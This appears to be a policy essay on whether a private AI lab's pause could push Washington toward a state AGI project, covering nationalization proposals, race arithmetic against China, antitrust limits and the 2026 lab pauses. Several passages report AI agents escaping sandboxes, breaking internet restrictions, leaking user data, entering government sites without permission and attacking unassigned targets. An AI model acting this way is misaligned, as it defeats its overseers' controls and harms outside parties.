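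Ackerman cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is uncharitable, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. His stronger evidence is that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and still works there. People who share none of Ackerman's politics might also think the government should have a say in such work.

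But he doesn't decide whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and suggests they may be doing both. This matters because seizing a real weapon would give the state control of it, whereas seizing a fraudulent company might leave the state with expensive data centres and a financial crisis. He also objects to the industry embedding itself in the security state, yet he proposes using a defence law.

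Ackerman says he wants to make the American left comfortable with talk of taking industries away from their owners. His argument therefore depends more on a change in who holds power in Washington than on any particular advance in AI.

A milder proposal is for the state to build its own AI while the AI companies stay privately owned. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, argue for this in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They were answering an article in which Altman described a choice between AI led by America and its allies and AI led by authoritarians, with "no third option". Their third option is "public AI", which combines government-owned systems with rules for private ones similar to those for public utilities.

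Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build more data centres, train models on its own cloud, organize public data for AI and hire AI experts. They argue that American security requires leadership in AI, and that depending on a few dominant companies for it is risky because they can abuse their power. They also argue that relying on contractors has left the government worse at doing things itself, citing the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act's website. Finally, they think even a remote risk of human extinction means the government should be at the forefront of safety research.

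They also worried that a contractor might withhold important services because its leaders disagreed with government policy. Their example was Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network used in the war in Ukraine. A closer example came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", as Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* reports. The company was willing to supply the military with exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the dispute showed that a company's principles could limit what the government did with its models.

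Sitaraman and Pascal's plan does not depend on a crisis, and parts of it could begin at any time. An existing programme gives researchers access to computing power and data, though Sitaraman and Pascal consider it too small and not truly public. Their colleague Joel Dodge has proposed using the Defense Production Act to create a public cloud, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a later study of nine countries, in which Sitaraman and Karun Parek found approaches to public AI ranging from outsourcing to the fusion of state and company.

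The purpose of public AI is to give the government skills and bargaining power, so it would not be an AGI project. The difficulty is cost. Sitaraman and Pascal expect employees with a sense of mission to be cheaper than contractors. That may be true for ordinary software, but it seems unlikely for people whom frontier labs want to hire. Still, a government with its own data centres, models and experts could much more easily start an AGI project later.

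### Altman's remark

Altman said that AGI might be better as a government project while answering questions on X on 28 February 2026, a remark the press discussed in early March. He also called such a project unlikely and said that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was "super important", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

The timing explains some of the attention. The day before, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of the dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI had announced its own agreement to work on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said OpenAI had moved quickly to calm things down. According to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026), the fight had raised the prospect of the government nationalizing a lab, and Altman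 felt this threat was behind many of the questions he was getting.

Altman's published remarks give no reasons, so they are hard to assess as an argument. He might have been thinking of safety, money, public legitimacy or the Manhattan Project. His other statements are closer to supporting a partnership with government. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* reports that in November 2025 he suggested governments might build and own AI infrastructure and keep the financial gains. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that in September 2026 he praised the administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model and said closer engagement with governments would matter more as AI improved.

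During the same session on X, someone asked Altman's colleague Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. She said no, because OpenAI controlled which models it deployed. Altman's remark is evidence that people inside the labs take the idea seriously, but OpenAI was not offering to hand anything over.

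### Partnership without ownership

Other advocates want the state to do much more while the companies stay private. The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes this in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Operation Warp Speed was the partnership between the US government and drug companies that produced Covid vaccines within about a year. Laye wants to build an automated AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one.

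Under his plan, the government would define the target and the tests for whether it has been reached, pay for a few ambitious projects, and help coordinate computing power. It would also protect the labs from foreign spies. This comes close to a government-run project because officials would set the goal, but the companies would still control most of the work.

Laye cites a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered the government's role. They saw advantages in state leadership but doubted that the government could manage a large project directly, because the companies employed the people with the necessary skills. They also found a critical gap in the labs' security, so they shared much of Aschenbrenner's worry about theft, but they thought the government should respond as the labs' security partner.

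Laye says the workshop "confirmed" that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible. Eleven people's forecasts cannot confirm that, and his reasons include the current administration's view of the economy, which could change. He is also certain that a well-coordinated programme would reach its target in one year, but he offers little support beyond the vaccine precedent, and vaccine makers had an established way to test whether their product worked.

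Benson Pham, a 2026 political science graduate, has a more detailed plan in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. He argues that China threatens the American lead, and that companies can't solve the practical problems of AGI alone. New data centres in some places may wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and no company can build transmission lines across several jurisdictions or set energy policy. But he thinks the government would be bad at picking the winning company or technology, so it should provide the conditions for AGI and let companies compete to build it.

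His proposed National AGI Consortium would coordinate energy and computing power, fund shared research such as safety tests, and keep federal purchasing competitive. Private members would hold a majority on its board and match federal money with their own. Congress would have to renew it every five years. Despite its name, the consortium could not develop AGI products itself, so it would help other people's AGI projects.

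Pham bases much of this on SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip makers formed with the Pentagon in the 1980s after Japanese companies had overtaken them. The government paid about $870 million over the consortium's life, and the companies paid almost as much. The members set the research agenda, and in 1994 the board voted to stop taking federal money after 1996. Pham credits the consortium with restoring American leadership in chips. Even if he is right, SEMATECH's members all wanted to make more chips, so its design doesn't show how to handle a member that wants to stop.

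Pham's other main example is the mobilization of American industry in the Second World War. As he says, Roosevelt put business executives in charge of production and did not nationalize Detroit's factories. But Roosevelt's government did seize dozens of private plants and businesses, mostly because of labour disputes. The wartime partnership worked partly because everyone knew the state could take over a company that refused to cooperate.

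Pham expects a rival power's success to prompt action, as Sputnik did in 1957. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* focuses on the companies' independence. It favours a partnership in which companies lead innovation but do not gain "private sovereignty" over national defence, which would leave the state dependent on companies with no duty to cooperate in a crisis. People who hold this view could accept a private AI industry and still be alarmed if one company paused development.

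### How a pause would affect each argument

Critics of the labs often complain both that the companies are racing recklessly towards something they themselves call dangerous and that private executives control an asset the whole country depends on. A lab that stops to its own disadvantage looks less reckless, but stopping also strengthens the complaint about control, because an executive has just decided how fast an important national capability will grow. Which effect is larger depends on the audience.

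The effect of a pause also depends on who stops and for how long. A pause by every lab would weaken the case for a central project, but a pause by only one would strengthen it, because the companies would seem unable to slow down together. Six weeks would make little difference to a lab's finances, but a year without a new model could be ruinous if models lose their value as quickly as Schneier and Sanders think.

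A pause would most strengthen the arguments about private control, and most of the people who make them are not asking for a race to AGI. Aschenbrenner's argument could lead to such a race, but a pause doesn't much change its central premise, which is that China can steal the models. If officials took over a lab in response to a pause, they might therefore use the case for public ownership to justify a race that many of its supporters oppose. The effects in the table are inferences from each argument's premises.

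| Argument | Main premise | Effect of a lab's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Security (Situational Awareness) | Private labs cannot stop China from stealing their models | Leaves this premise alone, since existing models can still be stolen; strengthens the claim that officials should decide when to delay |
| One project for safety (Barnett and Scher describe it but reject it) | Competing labs cannot slow down enough on their own | Strengthens it if rivals continue; weakens it if they all stop |
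| Rescue after a crash (Schneier and Sanders) | The labs are useful to the public but may never satisfy investors | Leaves it alone if short; strengthens it if long enough to damage the business |
| Confiscation (Ackerman) | A few unaccountable owners hold a dangerous weapon | Weakens the charge of recklessness; strengthens the objection to private control |
| Public AI (Sitaraman and Pascal) | The government should not depend on a few dominant companies | Strengthens it, especially if agencies were counting on the next model |
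| Altman's remark (Slashdot) | None given | Leaves it alone |
| Warp Speed for AI (Washington Examiner) | Companies have the talent, and the state can set goals and protect them | Weakens it, because the plan needs willing companies |
| AGI consortium (Hamiltonian Journal) | Companies cannot solve problems of energy and infrastructure alone | Mostly leaves it alone |
| No private sovereignty (Boston Global Forum) | Companies should not decide matters of national defence by themselves | Strengthens it |

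## By what steps could one lab's pause lead to a state project?

A private pause could lead to a state project only by creating a problem that officials feel they must solve, and only if they decide that rival companies, regulation or diplomacy can't solve it. The pause itself gives Washington no new money or legal powers. Officials might fear that China will take the lead, or conclude from the lab's reasons for stopping that AI is a weapon. Government agencies might lose a supplier. The lab might run short of money, or its staff and computers might become available to the state.

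In 2026, Alex Karp, David Sacks and OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao all made remarks that seem to link caution or alarm in the industry to a government takeover. Their claims are narrower, and none of them was talking about a lab that had paused.

### Falling behind China

If the leading lab paused while Chinese labs continued, officials might conclude that the American lead depended on a company that no longer wanted to defend it. But the pause would justify a state project only if it put the country's lead at risk, not just the company's. When another American lab is close behind, the easier outcome is that this lab takes the lead and Washington does very little.

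Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that might one day design their own successors, argues that one lab could pause immediately but that this "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else. The company expected to slow down or pause if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic was arguing for coordination, but if it is right, a unilateral pause would probably also create little pressure for a state project, because the country would still have a front-runner.

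Suppose the leading US lab is g = 2 months ahead of the next US lab and c = 6 months ahead of the best Chinese lab. It pauses for d = 12 months while everyone else continues at the same speed. If we measure progress in months and put the paused lab at 0, the second US lab moves from −2 to 10 over the year, and the best Chinese lab moves from −6 to 6. The US lead falls from six months to four. The country loses only the two months that the second lab needs to catch up with the paused one, because after that the second lab advances the American frontier at the usual speed. The US lead after a unilateral pause is therefore c − min(d, g).

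If every US lab stops, the American frontier stays at zero while the best Chinese lab still moves from −6 to 6. The US lead, c − d, is then −6 months, so China finishes the year six months ahead.

| Length of pause | US lead if only the leader stops | US lead if the nearest US lab still working began 5 months behind | US lead if all US labs stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
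| 6 months | 4 months | 1 month | 0 |
| 12 months | 4 months | 1 month | −6 months |

On these figures, the competitive case for state action is weak after a unilateral pause of any length and strong after a long coordinated one. For a pause as short as Anthropic's six-week delay, the number of labs that join makes no difference, because no rival has time to overtake the leader. The middle column shows that a pause can be damaging even if some labs don't join. The damage depends on how far behind the leader the nearest American lab that keeps going was when the pause began.

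The calculation assumes that Chinese labs would advance just as quickly if American labs stopped. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that Chinese labs have stayed close partly through loopholes in export controls and partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American models stopped improving, Chinese labs would have nothing new to copy. If they advanced at half their usual speed during a 12-month coordinated pause, they would gain six months and draw level, so the US lead would be zero instead of −6 months. A unilateral pause would slow them much less, since they could still copy the second US lab's models.

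Anthropic has an interest in this argument because Chinese labs are copying its products and it wants tighter export controls. It acknowledges that estimates of the American lead are uncertain, and puts the lead at "at least several months". But the paper suggests that better enforcement could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With a lead of 18 months, all the US labs could stop for a year and still be six months ahead. Export controls, which supporters usually present as a way to win the race, would also give officials less reason to panic about a pause.

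Officials may not do this arithmetic. "America's top AI lab stops while China continues" would be an accurate headline after a unilateral pause, and it would sound much worse than losing two months. US labs and policymakers fear that even a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The industry has encouraged this way of thinking. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, telling the new president that America had to win "the AI War".

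A mistaken fear has driven a state project before. *Are you really in a race?* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner, on the Manhattan Project scientists, who believed until Germany surrendered that they might be racing Hitler to the atomic bomb. Germany had no bomb programme of comparable size. The Allies had trouble finding this out during a war, whereas anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. But outsiders can't test the models those companies keep private, so people could still make alarming guesses about them.

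A lab might also be two months ahead overall but much further ahead in one ability that the government cares about. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Anthropic, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in a month with access to Mythos than in all of 2025. If Anthropic had paused then, officials might have thought that no American rival could make up for the loss.

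That advantage may not have lasted long. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, which suggests that a second lab had formidable hacking abilities about three months later. Anthropic would also still have had Mythos after a halt to training. Officials could have asked for access or ordered Anthropic to provide it, and either would have been much quicker than starting a laboratory.

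Zhao's remark concerns the race with China. In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of AI companies that asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Zhao wrote in a signatory comment, saved by a user called akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, that coordination between American labs was feasible and might even be straightforward, but that an arms race with China was a much larger threat. He recalled that the Manhattan Project's scientists had thought they might ignite the atmosphere and had tested the bomb anyway, and he feared that "actors" in an AI race would take similarly excessive risks.

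Axios summarized this as a warning that the fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. That is a fair reading, but Zhao didn't specifically mention governments. He also didn't predict that a state would take over the labs, or that a pause would make a takeover more likely. The two halves of his comment are in some tension, because if American labs can easily stop together, they can also easily use up the American lead, which would intensify the arms race he fears.

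### Losing a supplier

The government worries about frontier models, but it also uses them. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, noted reports in June that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. According to *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (Gioino, 2026), the Pentagon confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Opus had been key to its preparations for the US and Israeli strike on Iran. Contractors also depend on the labs. Palantir's military and intelligence software runs on models from several labs, and losing Claude would force the company to rebuild parts of that software mid-contract.

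Agencies would keep the models they had when a lab stopped training, and the lab could keep maintaining them. Problems would come later if an agency had planned around the next model, or if the lab decided that its existing models were unsafe and withdrew them. So this route leads to a state project only if the pause is long or unusually broad and no other company can do the work.

When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for using its models in early 2026, the government signed an agreement with OpenAI for classified work. Switching to a willing company is much easier than building a state laboratory. A coordinated pause would not necessarily remove this option, since the other labs could still sell the models they had already trained. Officials would lack a supplier only if they needed a better model than any that already existed.

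In March, Karp warned that an industry that took white-collar jobs and refused to work with the military would be nationalized. He expected what he called a horseshoe effect, in which the left and the right would agree only on nationalizing the industry. In his account, voters would be angry about jobs while officials were angry about the labs' refusal to cooperate.

A lab that paused would not fit this description well. It could keep supplying the military, and it would presumably put fewer people out of work if it stopped building stronger models. Karp's warning would apply only if officials treated a decision not to build the next model as a refusal to serve, which they might do in wartime. He also has a commercial reason to want the labs to cooperate, since Palantir sells software built on their models. By June he was more insistent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump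 agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Karp said "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, and that he had been telling other executives so for six months. He now put more of the blame on companies that boasted about replacing workers with AI.

### Taking a warning as news of a weapon

A lab that pauses has to explain why, and it will probably say that its models are becoming dangerous. Officials might infer that the country should build such models more carefully. They might also infer that something so dangerous is worth having, and only this inference points towards a state project to build AGI.

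The reaction to Mythos is the best available test, although it followed an announcement of a model's capabilities, not a pause in training. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by May 2026 the administration was reconsidering. On 2 June Trump signed an order telling agencies to develop classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could volunteer to let the government examine them for up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it didn't define.

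The government had therefore begun treating some models as matters of national security within about two months of one lab's warning. It asked to inspect the models and restricted who could use them, but nobody ordered a lab to build anything. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes an AI pause, still thinks this is the wrong direction. It argues that Anthropic's account of the risks strengthens an existing American tendency to see AI as a weapon in the competition with China. It compares this with encryption, which the government classified as a weapon in the 1970s and then spent decades trying to keep out of civilian hands. The fight was long and damaging for the companies involved, but the government never took over writing encryption software, so the precedent is better evidence that a warning leads to controls than to a state project.

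Officials' response would also depend on how much of the warning they believed. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives an illustrative example of two countries deciding whether to rush towards superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If you expect your rival to rush, you do better by rushing too, because 50 percent is better than 60 and you would rather be in charge if humanity survives. But if you expect your rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50, and winning is unlikely to be worth that. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does.

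An official who accepted numbers like these would have a good reason to find out whether Beijing would agree to slow down. But one who believed that AI could decide a war, and thought extinction was science fiction, would want to rush whether or not Beijing agreed. A warning is therefore most likely to produce a state project when officials believe what it says about AI's power but not about extinction. A pause might make the extinction risk easier to believe, because a company that gives up revenue shows that it takes its own warning seriously. But it might also persuade a more hawkish official that the company had found something extraordinary.

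The alternatives to a state project already have supporters. On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement in which the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety asked the labs to jointly set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately, and to stay within it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted international cooperation. The White House was much less receptive in September, so regulation might come first from the states, which can restrict AI companies but are in no position to run a national AGI project.

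Sacks described another way alarm could lead to a takeover, through public opinion. In June, after leaving his post as White House AI adviser, he opposed Bernie Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of the largest AI companies but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives (Nusca, 2026, *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*). He blamed AI executives for advertising the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits. He wrote that Amodei and Altman had begun to retreat from their claims of massive job losses, but that the damage to public trust was done. He said he could "almost support" the proposal as a "stupidity tax".

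Sacks was therefore claiming that frightening talk, such as talk about jobs, makes nationalization popular. He thought nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun, and he wasn't recommending it. He considered a central government AI even more worrying than a central bank digital currency, because it would have more power over information and behaviour. By his reasoning, a pause with a frightening explanation could make things worse for the labs. But part of the public's distrust presumably comes from hearing companies describe a danger and then watching them build it, and a pause would at least remove that contradiction. Sanders's proposal was also very different from a programme to build AGI.

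### Rescuing a lab that runs short of money

Schneier and Sanders expect the government to step in if investors abandon the labs. A long pause could cause that loss of confidence.

Pausing would save a lab money at first, because training is one of its largest costs and customers would keep paying for its existing models. Revenue would fall later, as rivals released better ones, and the lab might still owe large sums for data centres it had agreed to rent. How long it could last would depend on its finances when it paused. Lichtenberg reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had annualized revenue of almost $47 billion and was on course for its first profitable quarter. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 alone. OpenAI would therefore rely more on its investors during a pause, and investors in a fast-growing company may have little patience with a decision to stop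 growing.

Officials would also have to believe that the lab's failure would hurt more than its shareholders. They might, since roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios. A short story, *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, imagines AI-related companies losing more than $800 billion in value within 48 hours of a pause. The figure is invented, but the story plausibly has investors care less about one company's lost sales than about why it stopped and whether other labs will do the same. After such a crash, a government might want to reassure markets that AI development would continue, and giving the remaining labs public money would be a quick way to do so.

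In June Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea of a partnership with them "a beautiful thing". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that his administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies. Lichtenberg objected that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year would in effect be a bailout.

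Sacks had ruled out a bailout in November 2025, while he was still advising the White House. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had just suggested that federal loan guarantees could lower the cost of its data centres, although the company then said it wasn't seeking any. Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks* reports his view that if one lab failed, others would take its place. The replaceability argument applies here too, because the failed lab's customers could move to its rivals within weeks, so the government would have little reason to save it.

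A lab that had chosen to stop would be an even less sympathetic candidate for a rescue. Officials could reasonably say that it should resume work and earn money before asking for public funds. If they did help, they might require the lab to resume training. That condition would bring the rescue closer to a state project, because the government would be paying the lab to pursue a goal the lab had given up. Without it, the state would own shares in a company that still wasn't training.

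### Taking over idle staff and computers

A state project would need researchers and chips, and a paused lab has plenty of both. This route only works if they are idle, though, and a pause alone may not leave them idle. Anthropic's researchers continued with smaller experiments during its delay. A lab's chips also run its existing models for customers, who would gladly use more capacity.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a single lab can hold back. A lab that is "burning a lead" slows down only as far as it can without falling behind, while a lab that is "dropping out of the race" accepts that others will pass it. A lab burning a lead will soon need its staff for the next model, so the government would have nobody to hire. A lab that drops out could still assign its staff to safety research and share the results with everyone. Its researchers would be easy to recruit only if it also dismissed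 them.

The government would also need particular researchers. jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the knowledge of a handful of researchers can decide whether a lab is at the frontier or only average, and that they are hard to substitute for one another because they have different specialties. A lab's past choices matter too. For example, OpenAI's early investment in models that reason step by step still helps it on mathematics and science tests. An agency would not gain the benefit of such choices by hiring a few hundred good engineers.

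Some of these people might not want to join a state project. Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic. One was Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining there and would be an obvious recruit for a state laboratory. He wrote that it seemed prudent to have the ability to slow down. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed despite being "deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful". Praneet Rathi of Anthropic was more positive about the state, but he envisaged it administering cooperation between the labs. Signing a statement is easy, and some signatories might change their minds if the country seemed to be in danger. Still, researchers who left a paused lab because they wanted to keep building could go to a rival, which would probably pay more than the state and would already have a model for them to work on.

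Computing power would be easier for a state project to get than staff, who might object to joining. Labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which could lease unused capacity to a government agency as easily as to another lab. But the agency would need a team capable of using it. Idle resources might make a state project cheaper once officials had decided on one, but they are unlikely to be the reason for the decision.

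### Asking permission for a joint pause

The competitive case for a state project is strongest when all the American labs stop together, and such a pause may need the government's permission because of antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. A lab that stops on its own hasn't agreed to anything, so it faces little risk under this law.

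The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other labs stop work on similar models until they have all dealt with the danger. The scheme raises little concern if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, but it might be illegal per se if the labs sign a formal agreement. An intermediate version, in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products.

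A pause works better when the labs make firm commitments, check on each other and punish cheating, but those same features would prove an illegal agreement in court. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient about a risk of catastrophe, as Felstead acknowledges, but a lab's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

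Amodei wrote on 12 September that the labs would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paid subscribers. The companies' public support for a slowdown doesn't prove that they agreed to one, but it can be enough to get them sued.

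Antitrust officials have mostly said the labs don't need special treatment. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the large labs from competition. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of that division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also thought the labs could cooperate on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

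Some of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that Woodward's model is a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks. Labs could probably exchange warnings about dangerous behaviour in their models on similar terms. But the policy does not necessarily cover a joint pause, which would be an agreement about how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that existing legal protections are only partial, which makes it important for labs to involve the government. The companies seem to agree. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they have asked both Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Contributors to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*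 (2026) were still debating in mid-November whether an exemption was needed.

Asking for permission would bring officials into a joint pause before it began. The Justice Department has a review process in which companies describe a plan and learn whether the department intends to challenge it. To use it, the labs would have to explain what they would stop, for how long, and how they would check on each other. In return for approval, officials could ask for changes, such as an exception for military work, a fixed end date or access to unreleased models. Congress could go further and require labs to stop at certain capability thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because labs obeying a law would not be conspiring, but the government would then decide the pace of AI development. This would give some agency the staff and technical knowledge that an AGI project would need,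 even though it would not itself be such a project. Carlsmith thinks that restraint tends to centralize power mainly when it has to be collective.

The same process makes it less likely that the whole industry would stop without officials knowing in advance. If officials feared that a joint pause would hand the lead to China, they could refuse permission, and the labs' lawyers would probably advise against going ahead. If they approved it, they would have accepted that risk in advance and would presumably have some plan for China, such as tighter export controls or a verified agreement. The exception would be if several labs stopped at about the same time, each insisting that it had made its own decision. They might not need permission for that, and it could reduce the country's lead as much as a formal agreement would, while giving officials no time to prepare.

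## What did Washington do when labs paused in 2026?

Two frontier labs stopped part of their training in the second half of 2026, the closest thing so far to a test of whether a private pause pushes officials towards a state AGI project. Washington's response was mild. President Trump refused to slow AI development, and people close to him told the labs to slow down on their own if they were worried. The White House then set up a task force and got the companies to sign a voluntary agreement.

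Officials mostly responded to the labs' requests rather than to their pauses. Trump made his best-known remarks in mid-September, between two OpenAI pauses, in reply to an essay in which Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

### What the labs stopped

| When | Lab | What it stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some frontier training | Two weeks | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox |
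| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Several security incidents |
| Late September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Worse results in safety tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people want |

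OpenAI moved resources to safety work during its August pause, as Heath reported, but it kept releasing new models, including GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within a week of that release, it said an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. In an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said he had not expected this so soon. He also said OpenAI must be willing to pause until it can make a convincing case that a model is safe. But an official who followed the news that month would have seen little reason to think OpenAI was falling behind.

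OpenAI's September pause came after more serious incidents. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that an agent working on a search task during training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Other OpenAI agents got into government websites without permission. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, although Webtekno thought it was unclear whether the pause was still in force when OpenAI wrote about it on 30 November.

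OpenAI says this pause hurt it competitively, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). An eleven-day pause may matter to a company whose rivals are only a few months behind, but officials in Washington would hardly see it as a loss of national capability.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no security incident prompted Anthropic's delay and that Amodei denied the company had any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic moved staff from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work. La Nación reports that more than 100 people moved, while UA.News reports that dozens had already moved and more than 100 others were being transferred.

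The company also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, to make the models' weights harder to steal. A lab that spends a pause on security weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a state project if the new defences work, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

### What the labs asked for

OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Pacing the Frontier*, in which lab employees asked the US to help develop ways to slow AI down, followed on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names senior signatories including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. On akrolsmir's copy of the list, 267 signatories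 (nearly a quarter) are anonymous.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one later, with a third party to support it. Experts told Nolan that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance so that somebody could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. This would give the state more power over AI, but as an overseer.

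Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

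Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Anthropic's six-week delay is roughly a tenth of the shorter period he had in mind.

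His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
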